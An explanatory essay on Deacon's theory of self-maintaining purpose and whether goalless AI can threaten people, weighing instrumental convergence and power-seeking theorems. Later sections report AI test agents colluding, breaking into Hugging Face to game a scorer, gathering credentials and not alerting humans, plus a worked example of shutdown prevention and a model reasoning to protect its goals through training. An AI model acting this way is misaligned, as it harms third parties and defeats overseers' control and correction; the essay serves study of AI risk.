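# Terrence Deacon on AI risk and whether machines without goals of their own can threaten humanity

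## What Deacon has said about AI and its dangers

Terrence Deacon is an American anthropologist and neuroscientist, now emeritus at the University of California, Berkeley. He holds that only systems that work to keep themselves in existence, as every living thing does, have purposes, and that today's artificial intelligence (AI) does not do this. If he is right, a chatbot wants nothing. Some researchers warn that advanced AI could kill everyone. If a machine that wants nothing cannot turn against people, then those warnings are confused, and any danger must come from the people who use it. Deacon's published remarks point toward this conclusion but do not quite state it. Whether it follows from his view of purposes is a separate question from whether that view is right.

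Deacon came to the subject indirectly, as he explained on Hunger for Wholeness, a podcast on science and religion, in *How Abstractions Impact Ecological Crisis with Terrence Deacon (Part 1)*. In the 1970s he was reading cybernetics and information theory, and he wrote his undergraduate thesis on Charles Sanders Peirce, the American philosopher who developed semiotics, the study of how one thing can stand for another. He went to Harvard hoping to read Peirce's unpublished papers, but never got to them and switched to neuroscience. His early work showed that the brain connections involved in human language have close counterparts in monkeys, so he wondered why monkeys don't talk. He tried to answer that in *The Symbolic Species* (1997), which argues that language and the human brain evolved together, and that words are an unusual kind of sign because they neither resemble what they refer to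 nor have any physical link with it. *Incomplete Nature* (2011) took on the larger question of how purpose, meaning and mind could arise from chemistry that has none of them. By then he had taught at Harvard for eight years, moved to Boston University in 1992, and later moved to Berkeley.

### Four terms

A language model is a neural network that engineers train on an enormous amount of text to predict what comes next, then train further to follow instructions and answer questions. The trained model is a very large set of numbers. Used by itself, it takes in text, produces text and stops. ChatGPT and Claude are products built on such models.

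An AI agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, so that it plans and takes actions as well as producing text. It might run a program, read the error message, change the program and try again. Engineers have to add a lot to the model to make this work, because language models are good at reasoning over the information they are given but less dependable at remembering things or doing a job the same way twice. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of the field, describes separate stores for memory, written-out skills for procedures the model would otherwise improvise, protocols for dealing with other software, and a surrounding "harness" that holds the constraints and feedback loops.

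Superintelligence means an AI that would outperform the best humans at nearly every intellectual task, including science and strategy. The term refers only to ability, so a superintelligent system might or might not feel or want anything.

An existential threat is something that could cause human extinction or permanently destroy humanity's prospects. A war that killed a billion people would not count if the survivors could rebuild. Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025) is typical of how people discuss whether AI poses such a threat. It is a podcast interview with Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that has warned about this for many years. The host, Spencer Greenberg, introduced it by asking whether superhuman AI differs fundamentally from nuclear weapons or pandemics, and how the "alien drives" that emerge in training complicate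 the control of systems that engineers grow more than they craft. A reader of Deacon would question the word "drives", because on his theory nothing matters to a trained network, so it has no drives in the sense that an animal has them.

### The interviews and talks, 2022 to 2026

In May 2022, half a year before ChatGPT came out, Deacon discussed his book *Incomplete Nature* with Jim Rutt in *Terrence Deacon on Mind's Emergence From Matter*, an episode of The Jim Rutt Show. Rutt did not ask about the dangers of AI. He compared Deacon's account of how life began to a machine-learning technique that sets two neural networks against each other, but Deacon did not take up the comparison. Deacon did discuss computers when Rutt asked what attention is. In the transcript, he replies that attention takes work, that nervous systems do this work to maintain themselves and the bodies they belong to,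 and that computing is therefore a poor model of them. He says there is "no one home" in computers because they do not feel and do nothing to keep themselves going. Earlier in the episode, he made the more general claim that a process that does not maintain itself has no self to preserve and no future to bring about, so nothing can be good or bad, or true or false, for it.

He returned to the contrast on 30 March 2023 in a talk at New York University on the difference between computing and thinking. According to the summary in NYU Humanities' *Signs of Artificial Life* (2023), he criticized the use of the single word "information" for three distinct things, as if what a signal means were just another property of the signal. He also criticized the picture of a symbol as a token that convention pairs with an object. Deacon thinks words can refer to absent things only because they grow out of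 simpler signs, such as likenesses and pointers, that creatures use in practical dealings with the world. The summary does not mention language models, though the point could easily be applied to a system that learns from tokens alone. He proposed replacing Descartes' "I think, therefore I am" with "I feel therefore I'm real."

Deacon's conversation on Hunger for Wholeness, which appeared in two parts in 2025, comes closest to the question of danger. In the first part the interviewer, Ilia Delio, a Catholic sister and theologian, wondered whether people were losing their biological roots and "becoming something artificial". Deacon said he was "very worried" about human beings acting as if they stood apart from nature, and also about "our misunderstanding of mind that we have now imported into our artificial intelligence". He thinks "artificial intelligence" is a terrible name and that "simulation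 of intelligence" would be accurate. The program contains no mind, he says, just as a simulated solar system contains no gravity, and the only value or truth in it is what people impose on it. He said he was worried about a mistake that people make, and did not say he was worried about anything the machines might do.

In the second part, *How to "Fall Up" into a Collective Future with Terrence Deacon* (Hunger for Wholeness, 1 September 2025), Delio asked, "can we evolve ourselves out of biological existence?" and whether machines were the next step for a species that had reached its limits, or were stifling it. Deacon called these terribly important questions to which we probably don't have the answers. He then mentioned a book he plans to write, with the possible subtitle "Why Computers Don't Think and Brains Don't Compute", and argued that people who confuse the two processes will not work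 out how to combine them well. He next raised the Greek myth of Narcissus, who stares at his own reflection until he dies, and said, "That's a possibility for us." Later he talked about dependence on technology and about "queen bees", his image for concentrated power. In these remarks, AI is a mirror or a tool, and the trouble starts with the people around it. Deacon was not especially gloomy; he called AI useful and spoke of a coming "symbiosis" between human and machine capacities.

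Two weeks later, on 17 September 2025, Robert Lawrence Kuhn's series Closer To Truth released *What Does Transhumanism Foreshadow?*, a 27-minute episode about AI and the technical enhancement of the human body. Deacon was one of eight guests. The series has also released his interview separately, as *Philosophy of Transhumanism & Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. The published descriptions include the phrase "the stakes and the dangers" but none of Deacon's answers, so this interview cannot be used as evidence for or against any reading of his views.

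Deacon's most recent statement dates from 8 May 2026, when he talked for nearly two hours with Daniel Faggella, whose series Worthy Successor is about which posthuman intelligences, if any, would deserve to steer the future after us. According to the notes to The Trajectory's *AI Is a "Deep Fake of Intelligence"* (2026), he argued that current language models are statistical models built from human text and that they neither live nor make meaning. He called them a "deep fake" of intelligence because they simulate language convincingly without wanting, knowing or caring about what is true. The new label is harsher than "simulation", because a deepfake, an AI-fabricated video or recording, can pass for the real thing in a way that a simulated planet cannot. The phrase can therefore be read as a warning about being deceived, although the notes do not spell one out.

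There is no written record of Deacon directly saying whether AI could exterminate humanity or seize control from it. Rutt did not ask him. Delio asked about people giving up their biological existence, not about machines ending it, and Deacon answered by referring to Narcissus. The notes from The Trajectory mention neither extinction nor takeover. Both may well have come up in that long conversation about what should come after humanity, but a label is not enough evidence to quote Deacon as having dismissed the risk.

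### Language models as symbolic DNA

Deacon has also written about language models, with two co-authors. The lead author, Parham Pourdavood, is a computational cognitive scientist who runs AI research at Human Energy, a project on the idea of a collective human mind. Deacon has taken part in that project too. In *Large Language Models as symbolic DNA of cultural dynamics*, Pourdavood, Jacob and Deacon (2025) propose that a language model does for human culture roughly what DNA does for a cell. They reject the common views that language models are autonomous intelligences or mere programmed mimicry.

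The comparison between language models and DNA rests on four features. First, training compresses the regularities of a vast body of writing into the model. Second, the result sits outside any living mind, much as DNA holds patterns useful to the cell in a molecule separate from the activity it helps to preserve. Third, the patterns decompress into new text when somebody uses the model. Fourth, the process is recursive, since what people make of the text goes back into the culture that the model drew on. On this account, DNA preserves useful patterns without explicitly referring to the cell's goal-directed processes, and a language model likewise preserves patterns of culture without understanding what it is like to live as a human being. The authors call the stored patterns "fossils", which keep traces of how meanings were connected and become meaningful again only when people reinterpret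 them.

This description is friendlier than "deep fake", and the two are not fully consistent, since a fake is a kind of mimicry. But they can be reconciled, because a fossil is good evidence of an animal without being a living one. The paper is mostly reassuring about danger. Pourdavood and colleagues see the value of language models in self-reflection and in playful hypothesis-making in a "low-stakes, simulated environment". Pourdavood presented the idea in Brussels on 12 September 2025, and the research centre that hosted the talk, CLEA (2025), referred in its summary to a "harmonious human-AI relationship".

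That seems a fair description of someone reading a chatbot's answer and deciding what to make of it. It fits an AI agent much less well. The paper may be right that meaning needs a human reader, but when a model outputs a command to delete files and a computer runs it at once, the files are gone whether or not anybody has interpreted the command.

### The argument in four steps

Deacon has not published an argument about AI risk. The argument below is a reconstruction that gets from his theory to the conclusion people tend to draw from it in the fewest steps. Here, a "goal of its own" means one that matters to the system because the system's continued existence depends on it. Winning is an assigned goal for a chess program, because a programmer supplied it and losing does the program no harm.

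1. Only a self-maintaining system has goals of its own.
2. Current AI is not a self-maintaining system.
3. Only something with goals of its own can itself be the source of a threat.
4. So the danger lies in what people do with AI.

Deacon stated the opening premise, about self-maintenance, in nearly those words on The Jim Rutt Show. He has also stated the premise about current AI, though in pieces. His remark that computers do nothing to maintain themselves was about computers in general, and he later applied the thought to AI by name, saying that AI contains no mind or value and that language models are not living systems. The word "current" matters because Deacon also told Rutt about a set of molecules, simpler than any bacterium, that would repair and reproduce itself, and he believes an experiment could produce it. His theory therefore leaves room for something artificial with goals of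 its own, though it would not look much like a language model.

Premise 3, that a thing without goals of its own cannot be the source of a threat, is an inference. Deacon never says it in the transcripts, and the theory of purpose in *Incomplete Nature* does not obviously commit him to it. Readers supply it themselves when they hear "it doesn't want anything" as good news. Many researchers on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend) deny it, because they think a system could harm people while pursuing an assigned goal.

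Deacon has said perhaps half of the conclusion. The dangers he names all arise from people: their confusion about minds, their fascination, their dependence, and their appetite for power. But he has not said that these are the only dangers. The conclusion is also ambiguous, because "what people do with AI" can be read broadly or narrowly. The broad reading includes building a system carelessly and losing control of it. This makes the conclusion true of practically any technology and would comfort nobody, since even an AI that wiped out humanity would count as something people had done. The narrow reading, which covers only deliberate misuse and foolish reliance, makes the conclusion a substantial claim. But it needs premise 3 at full strength, and that is the only premise for which there is no statement from Deacon.

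## What it takes for a system to have goals of its own

Deacon begins his account of purpose with the physics of heat, bathwater and crystals. Living things stay orderly in a world where order tends to decay, and he thinks explaining how they do this will also explain how anything came to have a goal. Premises 1 and 2 of the four-step argument depend on this claim. If self-maintenance gives a system goals of its own, then whether an AI has any depends on how it is organized, and its skill at conversation isn't evidence either way.

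### Three levels of dynamics

Deacon sorts processes by what they do when nothing opposes them. Homeodynamic processes run down toward equilibrium, where overall change stops. Hot coffee cools to room temperature, and a drop of ink spreads through a glass of water until the colour is even. Resisting this tendency takes work. A refrigerator stays cold inside only by releasing more heat into the kitchen than it removes from the food. Deacon told The Jim Rutt Show that the vast majority of processes in the universe are homeodynamic.

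Morphodynamic processes produce regular patterns while something flows through them. Deacon's usual example is the whirlpool over a bathtub drain. Although the water's orderly spin looks like a local reversal of the tendency toward disorder, it reduces interference within the flow, so the tub empties faster and the whirlpool uses up its own supply. Similarly, the hexagonal cells that form in a pan of heated oil carry heat away quickly and so even out the temperature difference that produced them. Deacon thinks that many 20th-century scientists went no further than this and treated life as one more example of self-organization, but an organism that worked like a whirlpool would speed up its own end.

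Teleodynamic systems (from *telos*, Greek for "end") combine two or more self-organizing processes, each of which supplies conditions the others need and keeps them from exhausting themselves. When something damages such a system, these processes move it back toward a whole that does not exist at that moment. This is Deacon's minimal version of teleology, or being directed toward an end.

### The autogen

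Deacon's worked example is the autogen, which he describes in *How Molecules Became Signs* (2021) as a virus that could reproduce without a host. He wanted a model so simple that he could not sneak any purpose in at the start. The autogen combines two kinds of chemistry common in living cells.

In reciprocal catalysis, catalyst A speeds up a reaction that produces catalyst B, and B speeds up a reaction that produces A. Both multiply explosively until the raw materials run out, and then the catalysts drift apart. In self-assembly, which is how the protein shell of a virus forms, molecules of the right shape stick together until they close into a container, provided that enough of them are nearby.

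Now suppose that a by-product of the catalytic loop is the molecule that forms shells. Shell parts will be most plentiful where the catalysts are most active, so shells will tend to close around catalysts. The enclosed catalysts soon use up the raw material trapped with them, and the reaction stops. The closed autogen may then drift inert for a long time, until a collision or heat cracks the shell and the catalysts spill out. If there is fresh raw material nearby, the reaction starts again and makes more catalysts and shell parts, and a new shell closes. With enough surplus, two shells close instead of one, and the autogen has reproduced.

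After enough of these cycles, none of the autogen's original molecules need remain, but a set of constraints persists. Deacon uses "constraint" to mean whatever narrows the range of things that can happen. Here the constraints include the closeness of the catalysts to one another and the link between catalysts and shell. He compares the autogen to a car engine, which also goes through a cycle and returns to its starting state. The engine's work turns the wheels, whereas the autogen's work rebuilds the conditions for its own next cycle.

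Deacon thinks good and bad begin with the autogen, because it tends toward a result and can fail to reach it, whereas a rock that breaks has not failed at anything. A broken autogen can rebuild where raw material is plentiful, but its parts drift away where it is scarce, so some surroundings are better for it than others. Deacon also describes a slightly more complicated autogen, with spots on its shell where molecules of raw material stick and weaken it, so that it would tend to break open where it could rebuild. He calls this responsiveness the simplest form of sentience, though he grants that it involves no knowledge.

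A skeptic could object that rebuilding only looks good for the autogen to us, and isn't good for the autogen itself. Deacon makes much the same objection to a rival theory, on which life began with RNA molecules that copied themselves. He writes that whether such a molecule copies itself is a success or failure only from an outside observer's point of view. Deacon can answer that damage to an autogen sets off the work that repairs it, and that nothing like this happens in a bare strand of RNA. This is a real difference in organization, but whether it is enough to bring value into the world is a philosophical question that building an autogen would not settle. Nobody had built one by 2021, and in his reply to sixteen commentaries, *Minimal Properties of a Natural Semiotic System* (2023), Deacon still called it a thought experiment, though one that chemists could test.

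Deacon's remark that computers do nothing to maintain themselves follows from this model. Even a single neuron works to keep its own metabolism going while its neighbours disturb it. A computer chip does no such work, so people have to supply its power and replace its broken parts. In *Incomplete Nature*, Deacon says computations lack sentience because they are not organized teleodynamically, an objection that would apply whatever they ran on. He did not tell Rutt whether engineers could ever organize a machine teleodynamically. Nothing in the model seems to rule it out, since the constraints outlast the particular molecules that carry them.

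### Applying the criterion

The whirlpool doesn't have goals of its own, since it speeds up its own end. A candle flame comes closer, because its heat vaporizes the wax that keeps it burning. Deacon borrows this example from the philosopher Mark Bickhard, who distinguishes a process that keeps itself going from one that also maintains its *ability* to keep itself going. The flame is only the first kind, because it can't repair its wick.

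A thermostat shows goal-directed behaviour, meaning that it reliably steers toward a result and adjusts to obstacles. If someone opens a window in January, the falling temperature bends a metal strip, which closes a switch and turns on the furnace. The anthropologist Gregory Bateson used this loop to illustrate his definition of information as a difference that makes a difference. Deacon learned a lot from Bateson but thinks the definition contains a pun, since "to make a difference" can also mean "to matter". The temperature makes a difference to the thermostat only in the physical sense, because the thermostat loses nothing if the furnace fails and the people in the freezing house suffer.

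Viruses are a borderline case. The polio virus has a shell, as an autogen does, with RNA inside, but it has no catalytic loop to make new parts, so an infected cell makes them. By Deacon's criterion, the virus alone does not maintain itself, though the virus and the cell together contain all the processes it needs. A language model depends on people in a somewhat similar way. The company that runs it earns money, pays for electricity and replaces failed chips. One could say that the larger system, which includes the company's employees and customers, maintains itself, but those people already had goals.

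A robot that recharges itself, such as a vacuum cleaner that returns to its dock, is an engine with a good refuelling routine. It looks a bit like an animal going to find food, because it would stop without energy, but it uses that energy to clean the floor and none of it to make new wheels or a new battery. A robot that also repaired itself and made its own spare parts would be much harder to classify.

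Finally, an AI agent might be instructed to keep running the same server that it runs on. There are two reasons to think this agent is not teleodynamic, even though its work preserves the conditions of its own operation. First, it doesn't produce the chips, the power or the model it runs on. Second, as Jaeger (2023) points out about algorithms in general in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, people can store, erase and reload a program as often as they like without affecting how well it works. A dead organism cannot be restored this way. Keeping the server up is an assigned goal, and an operator can replace it by typing a new instruction. The agent might still defend the server persistently, because staying in operation is useful for almost any goal (the thesis of instrumental convergence), but that would not make the goal its own in Deacon's sense.

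Premise 2 therefore seems true of current AI systems. It is harder to tell whether self-maintenance is as important as premise 1 implies.

### Do goals come in degrees?

Michael Levin, a developmental biologist at Tufts University, doubts that nature contains a line like the one Deacon draws. His Noema essay *Living Things Are Not Machines (Also, They Totally Are)* has a joking list of people you should never hire, which includes a heating technician who doesn't believe that thermostats have "nano-goals". Levin seems to think that we should credit a system with goals when doing so helps us predict or control it, and that this can help even with very simple systems.

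Levin and Deacon discussed this in April 2025. According to the philosopher Matthew Segall's *Goals Go All the Way Down*, on Footnotes2Plato, Levin argued that any system capable of error already has norms, and that even models of simple gene networks can learn. Levin's best evidence comes from embryos. His laboratory can make a complete eye grow on a developing frog's belly by altering the frog's electrical gradients. Sometimes the surrounding cells resist and the body develops normally. It is hard to describe this without saying that the tissue, which has no brain, steers toward a target shape.

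Levin mentioned that a paramecium, a single-celled organism, can learn from reward and punishment. Deacon replied by asking who benefits. He argued that talk of better and worse needs something for which things go better or worse. The paramecium qualifies because it can starve, but it is not obvious what would qualify in a thermostat.

Deacon and Levin disagree less than it first appears. Deacon also recognizes degrees, since he distinguishes the bare responsiveness of an autogen or a plant from the richer sentience of animals whose brains model the world. They differ over whether some systems have no agency at all. In a comment on Segall's post, Levin wrote that "it's all about the observer" and that noticing agency in something as minimal as a sorting algorithm takes hard work. If agency depends on the observer, then AI agents have many goals, because nobody can predict what they will do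 without mentioning goals. This view is useful, but it does not answer Deacon's question of whether things can go well or badly for the system itself, as they can for an animal that no one is watching.

Functionalists give a different reason for thinking that machines can have goals. They define a mental state by its causes, its interactions with other states, and the behaviour it leads to. On this view, a system has a goal if some internal state represents an outcome and guides its choice of actions, including new actions when the old ones fail. It doesn't matter what the system is made of or how it stays in existence. People attribute goals to each other in roughly this way, without considering metabolism.

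Functionalists can also point out that many human goals have nothing to do with survival, and that some, such as a hunger striker's, work against it. Jaeger acknowledges such cases but says that most self-sacrifice in nature helps relatives or other members of the species, and that human suicide is a rare exception that takes great effort. Deacon could reply that only a being that already maintains itself can come to have such goals. That may be true of every creature with goals so far, but it is a fact about where the capacity came from, and a functionalist will ask why nothing else could produce it. *Can computers create meaning* (2021) criticizes Deacon by name on related grounds, calling the assumption that a cognitive being must be autonomous "biologism", a faulty extension of biological reasoning to computers.

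An experiment with simulated creatures slightly complicates the functionalist case. Albantakis (2017), in *A Tale of Two Animats*, describes tiny neural networks that evolved to control creatures that must catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones. After 60,000 generations, 13 of 50 populations had produced creatures that did this perfectly. In seven of these, signals ran only forward from sensors to motors, and in the other six some elements fed back on each other. Albantakis argues that only a network with feedback contains a unified entity, whose parts constrain one another, so only there could a goal belong to the system itself. Equally good behaviour can evidently come from very different internal structures, but most functionalists can accept this because they care about internal states as well as behaviour. Albantakis's criterion also differs from Deacon's. None of these creatures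 maintains itself, and she says that even the unified ones are a long way from having goals.

This dispute is partly about the word "goal". Premise 1 is close to true by definition, because "goal of its own" already refers to a system's continued existence. A functionalist can accept the premise and add that AI has goals in another sense, which is good enough for explaining what an AI does. The definition does not show which sense matters for assessing danger.

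### Building a machine that maintains itself

Johannes Jaeger, a biologist and philosopher in Vienna, reaches the same verdict on AI as Deacon, using the idea of autopoiesis, the self-production of organisms. A cell's metabolism makes proteins and fats. These fold and assemble properly only in the controlled chemical conditions inside the cell, which depend on a membrane built from the same proteins and fats. Because each part of this cycle needs the others, the cell's most basic goal is to keep the cycle going, and nobody gave it that goal. Someone always gives an algorithm its objective, even if the objective is as broad as finding patterns in text. Putting the algorithm in a robot doesn't change this, in Jaeger's view, because engineers still have to supply the sensors, the motors and the rules that connect them to the program.

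Jaeger agrees that a computer could simulate self-production, and notes that simple programs already do. He thinks a simulation would fall short because its software would still be separate from its hardware, whereas a cell's instructions build the machinery that reads them. A machine without this separation would need to build its own hardware from far more flexible materials than engineers now have. He predicts that general intelligence, if anyone ever creates it, will come from a biology laboratory. He has since repeated the main claim on a podcast. The Transmitter's *Johannes Jaeger explains why we should care* summarizes it as saying that living beings must continually regenerate themselves and that AI "does not and cannot".

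Jaeger draws on *Incomplete Nature* throughout, so his argument is not quite independent support for Deacon. He also overreaches in one place, where he wrote that AI algorithms would rely on human beings to mediate their effects on the world for the foreseeable future. AI agents now run commands on other computers with no person in between, and they gained this ability without any self-production.

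Some engineers are trying to build machines that come up with their own purposes, which is different from building machines that maintain themselves. Hegelich, Prenkaj and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension*, agree that a language model has no self-directed mechanism for generating goals, and they propose an architecture that constructs new purposes whenever the old ones stop being productive. But the designers would build in the directive to construct them. By Deacon's criterion, that directive would be an assigned goal with unusually open-ended results, and the system would have no more at stake than a thermostat does.

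Jaeger concludes that people should worry about harmful uses of today's narrow AI. Ali Hossaini, of the engineering department at King's College London, starts from similar biology but worries about machines that could maintain and copy themselves. In *Modelling the Threat from AI* (2025), he argues that researchers who fear superintelligence are wrong to focus on intelligence, which does not motivate anything by itself. The need to survive does, and evolution produced it in bacteria long before there were brains. A virus outside a cell is inert, but a bacterium captures energy and uses it to maintain and copy itself. Hossaini thinks a machine that used energy in this way, which he calls a "biodigital agent", could spread like zebra mussels or smallpox without being intelligent. He notes that bacteria already kill more people than smart bombs do.

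He proposes engineering standards that would stop machines from harvesting energy directly from their surroundings, energy audits of digital networks to find unexplained consumption, and containment plans modelled on epidemic control. He suggests that biodigital agents may already live on the internet "for all we know", but he offers no evidence of any, and as far as he knows computer viruses do not mutate on their own. The energy rule would block a harmless solar-powered road sign, yet it might miss a self-copying program that ran on stolen computing time, because the program would harvest no energy directly. Deacon's model suggests watching for systems that get their own energy and use it to make the parts they need to keep doing so.

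If Deacon is right, anyone who built a machine that really thinks would make premise 2 false, because such a machine would have to maintain itself. It would have something to lose if it were switched off, so people could no longer take comfort in the idea that it doesn't want anything. Engineers could still let a machine find its own power and fix its own faults without closing the loop, as long as people kept control of making new parts.

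## Whether a machine without purposes of its own can act against people

Taken literally, premise 3 is false, because an asteroid has no goals of its own and could still kill everyone. The premise is more plausible if it means that a machine without goals of its own would not resist people's efforts to stop it. An asteroid will not dodge a spacecraft sent to deflect it, whereas people fear advanced AI partly because it might find a way around whatever they did to stop it. Many alignment researchers think an assigned goal is enough to make an AI do this, although it is natural to think that it would need a stake in the outcome.

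### Instrumental convergence

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made the argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), using the example of a robot that plays chess. Unless its designers are careful, he wrote, the robot will resist being turned off, because a robot that is off wins no games. For similar reasons, it will try to copy itself and acquire resources. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, quote his prediction that AIs will have "a strong drive toward self-preservation" unless someone builds them otherwise. By "drive" he meant a tendency that comes with pursuing almost any goal competently, which is much less than an animal's drive.

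The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this idea instrumental convergence in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) and popularised it in *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom argued that very different final goals favour the same intermediate steps, including staying in operation, keeping one's goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent and gaining resources. There are exceptions, since a system whose only goal was to be off would have no reason to stay on.

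Suppose an AI agent has ten tasks to do, each worth one point, and an operator plans to shut it down after the third. The agent can prevent the shutdown, but this takes as long as one task. It scores 3 if it does nothing and 9 if it prevents the shutdown, so a program that picks the higher score will prevent it, without needing any wish to live. The program doesn't have to be sure of success either. If a failed attempt still leaves time for two tasks, an attempt that works with probability *p* scores 2 + 7*p* on average, which is more than 3 whenever *p* is above one in seven.

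The operator in this example could avoid the result in two ways. One is to subtract points for interfering with the shutdown. A penalty above 6 would be enough here, but with a thousand tasks it would have to exceed 996. The other is to count only the work done before the scheduled shutdown, so that preventing the shutdown scores 2 and allowing it scores 3. Either remedy works only if somebody thinks of it and the trained system actually chooses its actions by the revised score.

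The argument therefore requires goal-directed behaviour, a goal that extends past the shutdown, and enough understanding to foresee the shutdown and act to prevent it. A thermostat meets only the first condition. None of the three requires a system to rebuild itself as Deacon's autogen does, so someone can accept everything he says about what it takes for a system to have its own goals and still expect the agent to prevent the shutdown.

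### The power-seeking theorem

Alexander Turner and colleagues put part of this argument in mathematical form in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). A policy is a rule for what to do in each situation, and it is optimal if no other rule earns more reward. In a simple example, an agent chooses between two doors. The left door leads to a single end state, and the right door leads to a room where the agent can choose among three others. If the reward for each end state is drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, all four are equally likely to have the highest reward. An agent following an optimal policy goes to the end state with the highest reward, so it takes the right door in three quarters of cases.

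Any four different rewards can be assigned to the end states in 24 orders. The highest reward is behind the left door in 6 of these and behind the right door in 18, whichever distribution the rewards come from. Turner and colleagues extended this kind of count to much larger environments that have suitable symmetries. If the lone end state is "switched off" and the others are things the agent could do while running, staying on is the better choice under most reward functions.

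The theorem concerns optimal policies, and trained models are not optimal. A network trained with rewards may not even choose its actions by predicting reward. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli dealt with part of this problem in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend to Seek Power* (2022), which replaces optimality with a weaker condition, roughly that changing a system's parameters can redirect it toward different outcomes. A second limit is harder to remove, because engineers choose rewards to get the behaviour they want, and a fact about most possible rewards may not hold for the few that anyone would use.

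Philosophers have criticized the inference from such results to catastrophe. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), J. Dmitri Gallow examined what decision theory implies about an agent with randomly selected desires. He found that such an agent is biased toward leaving less to chance, preserving its desires, and having more choices later. He found no bias toward the other items on Bostrom's list, and he concluded that the biases give at most weak support to Bostrom's fear of existential catastrophe. David Thorstad's *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* (2024) raised five challenges to the leading theorems. Keeping three end states open is far from disempowering humanity, since an agent can have many options without taking any from people.

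These criticisms matter a great deal for estimating how likely a catastrophe is. They give much less support to premise 3, the premise that a machine with no goals of its own cannot be a threat, because neither Gallow nor Thorstad argues that such a machine could not resist people.

### Deacon's simulated solar system

Deacon's comparison of AI with a simulated solar system might seem to provide the support the premise needs. On Hunger for Wholeness he said that such a simulation contains no mass or velocity and is "just the formal", with no grounding in the world. The philosopher John Searle made a similar point in 1980, remarking that nobody expects a computer simulation of a rainstorm to leave us all drenched.

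A simulated storm gets nothing wet if the weather model's output only appears on a screen. But if engineers connected the model to a dam's floodgates, a bad forecast could flood a valley, even though the storm was still only simulated. AI agents are connected to the world in this way, so an agent's command to delete files deletes real files.

Unlike simulated weather, a chess program's move is real and can win the game. A plan computed by a program can likewise work as well as the same plan made by a person. Deacon could be right that the program has no mind. His comparison would then support the premise that current AI has no goals of its own, but the program's outputs could still do harm.

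### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent had to attack a piece of software through one specified flaw and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data proving it had succeeded. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the tasks are impossible because the target program cannot be attacked through the specified flaw. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of these joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The attackers reached private database records and private code.

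Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed what happened in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work for METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, and the third was a contractor for it. They spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model and the rest on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

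According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, OpenAI first reported that its agents broke into Hugging Face to steal solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues found instead that the agents were mainly looking for clues about how to fool an automated scorer. Within hours of making contact, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they had also read the paper describing ExploitGym, and they concluded that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI was not running such a check, so the agents could have got full marks by handing in the flags they already had.

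The investigators used AI to classify the reasons that 100 agents expressed for joining during the busiest hour, and many agents gave more than one. Information about the scorer or access to it was cited by 97 agents, while 89 cited task solutions or records of earlier attempts. A broader interest in infrastructure or login credentials that the agents could share was also expressed by 66. That interest looks a lot like the resource-gathering that Omohundro predicted, since credentials are useful for almost any plan.

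The agents did not treat their own survival as precious. Many believed they had spoiled their chances by seeing a flag too early, and other agents recruited them for experiments that could end their runs. One agent still had a very large budget left when it wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Another estimated that its experiment had less than a 5% chance of helping and perhaps more than a 20% chance of ruining its task, so it called the experiment off. Both decisions make sense if staying in operation is worth only what it contributes to some further goal, whereas an instinct to survive would not explain both.

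An assigned goal explains much of this, with two complications. The instructions told agents to use only the specified flaw, so the agents were pursuing something closer to a passing score than to the task as described. They also shared discoveries that did nothing for their own scores. One researcher suggested that they had learned to collaborate in training, but Wijk and colleagues did not investigate this. Habits left by training should not all count as assigned goals, because the explanation would then fit anything an AI did. The test scores explain why the agents targeted Hugging Face, and a side effect of training may explain why so many of them did.

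The agents often recognized in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One acknowledged this but continued, citing "task impossible, peers doing it". Another agent refused to take part, and one vetoed a plan to email the owner of a dataset because it considered this social engineering. A scan of all the transcripts found at most six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did. *Training agents on the aftermath of their actions* suggests that in such incidents a model can explain the consequences of an action but gives them little weight after a long effort to get past an obstacle. This explanation does not require the machine to have goals of its own either.

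The evidence has weaknesses. The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although some of the attackers were running on the same model. They found that it tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about, and they did not have time to check the classification of motives in detail. Because the incident was an accident, there was no comparison group of agents whose tasks were all possible. Still, nobody disputes that the agents broke in. The harm was nowhere near an existential threat. The agents rarely reasoned about people, and they worked against the people at Hugging Face without being hostile to them.

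### Protecting goals and avoiding shutdown

In Bostrom's list, a system has reason to keep its goals unchanged because a future version with different goals would not pursue the present ones. Axel Højmark and Ezra Newman of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, came across this kind of reasoning in GLM-5.3, a Chinese language model. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) describes transcripts from standard tests that did not mention training or future models. The model still occasionally reasoned that its answers might become training data and that a bad action now could make similar actions more likely later, and it took this into account when deciding what to do.

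In these examples the model seemed to be protecting goals that it believed its developers wanted. That is reassuring, but a model with bad goals could protect them in the same way, by behaving well until training was over. Højmark and Newman did not run an experiment to find the cause, but their best guess is that the habit came from training by trial and error, in which models learn to reason about what earns reward. OpenAI has described a related habit, which it calls metagaming, and notes that a model can correctly recognize a safety test and still be wrong about which behaviour the test rewards. If Højmark and Newman's guess is right, an external training signal produced something that resembles an animal guarding its own character.

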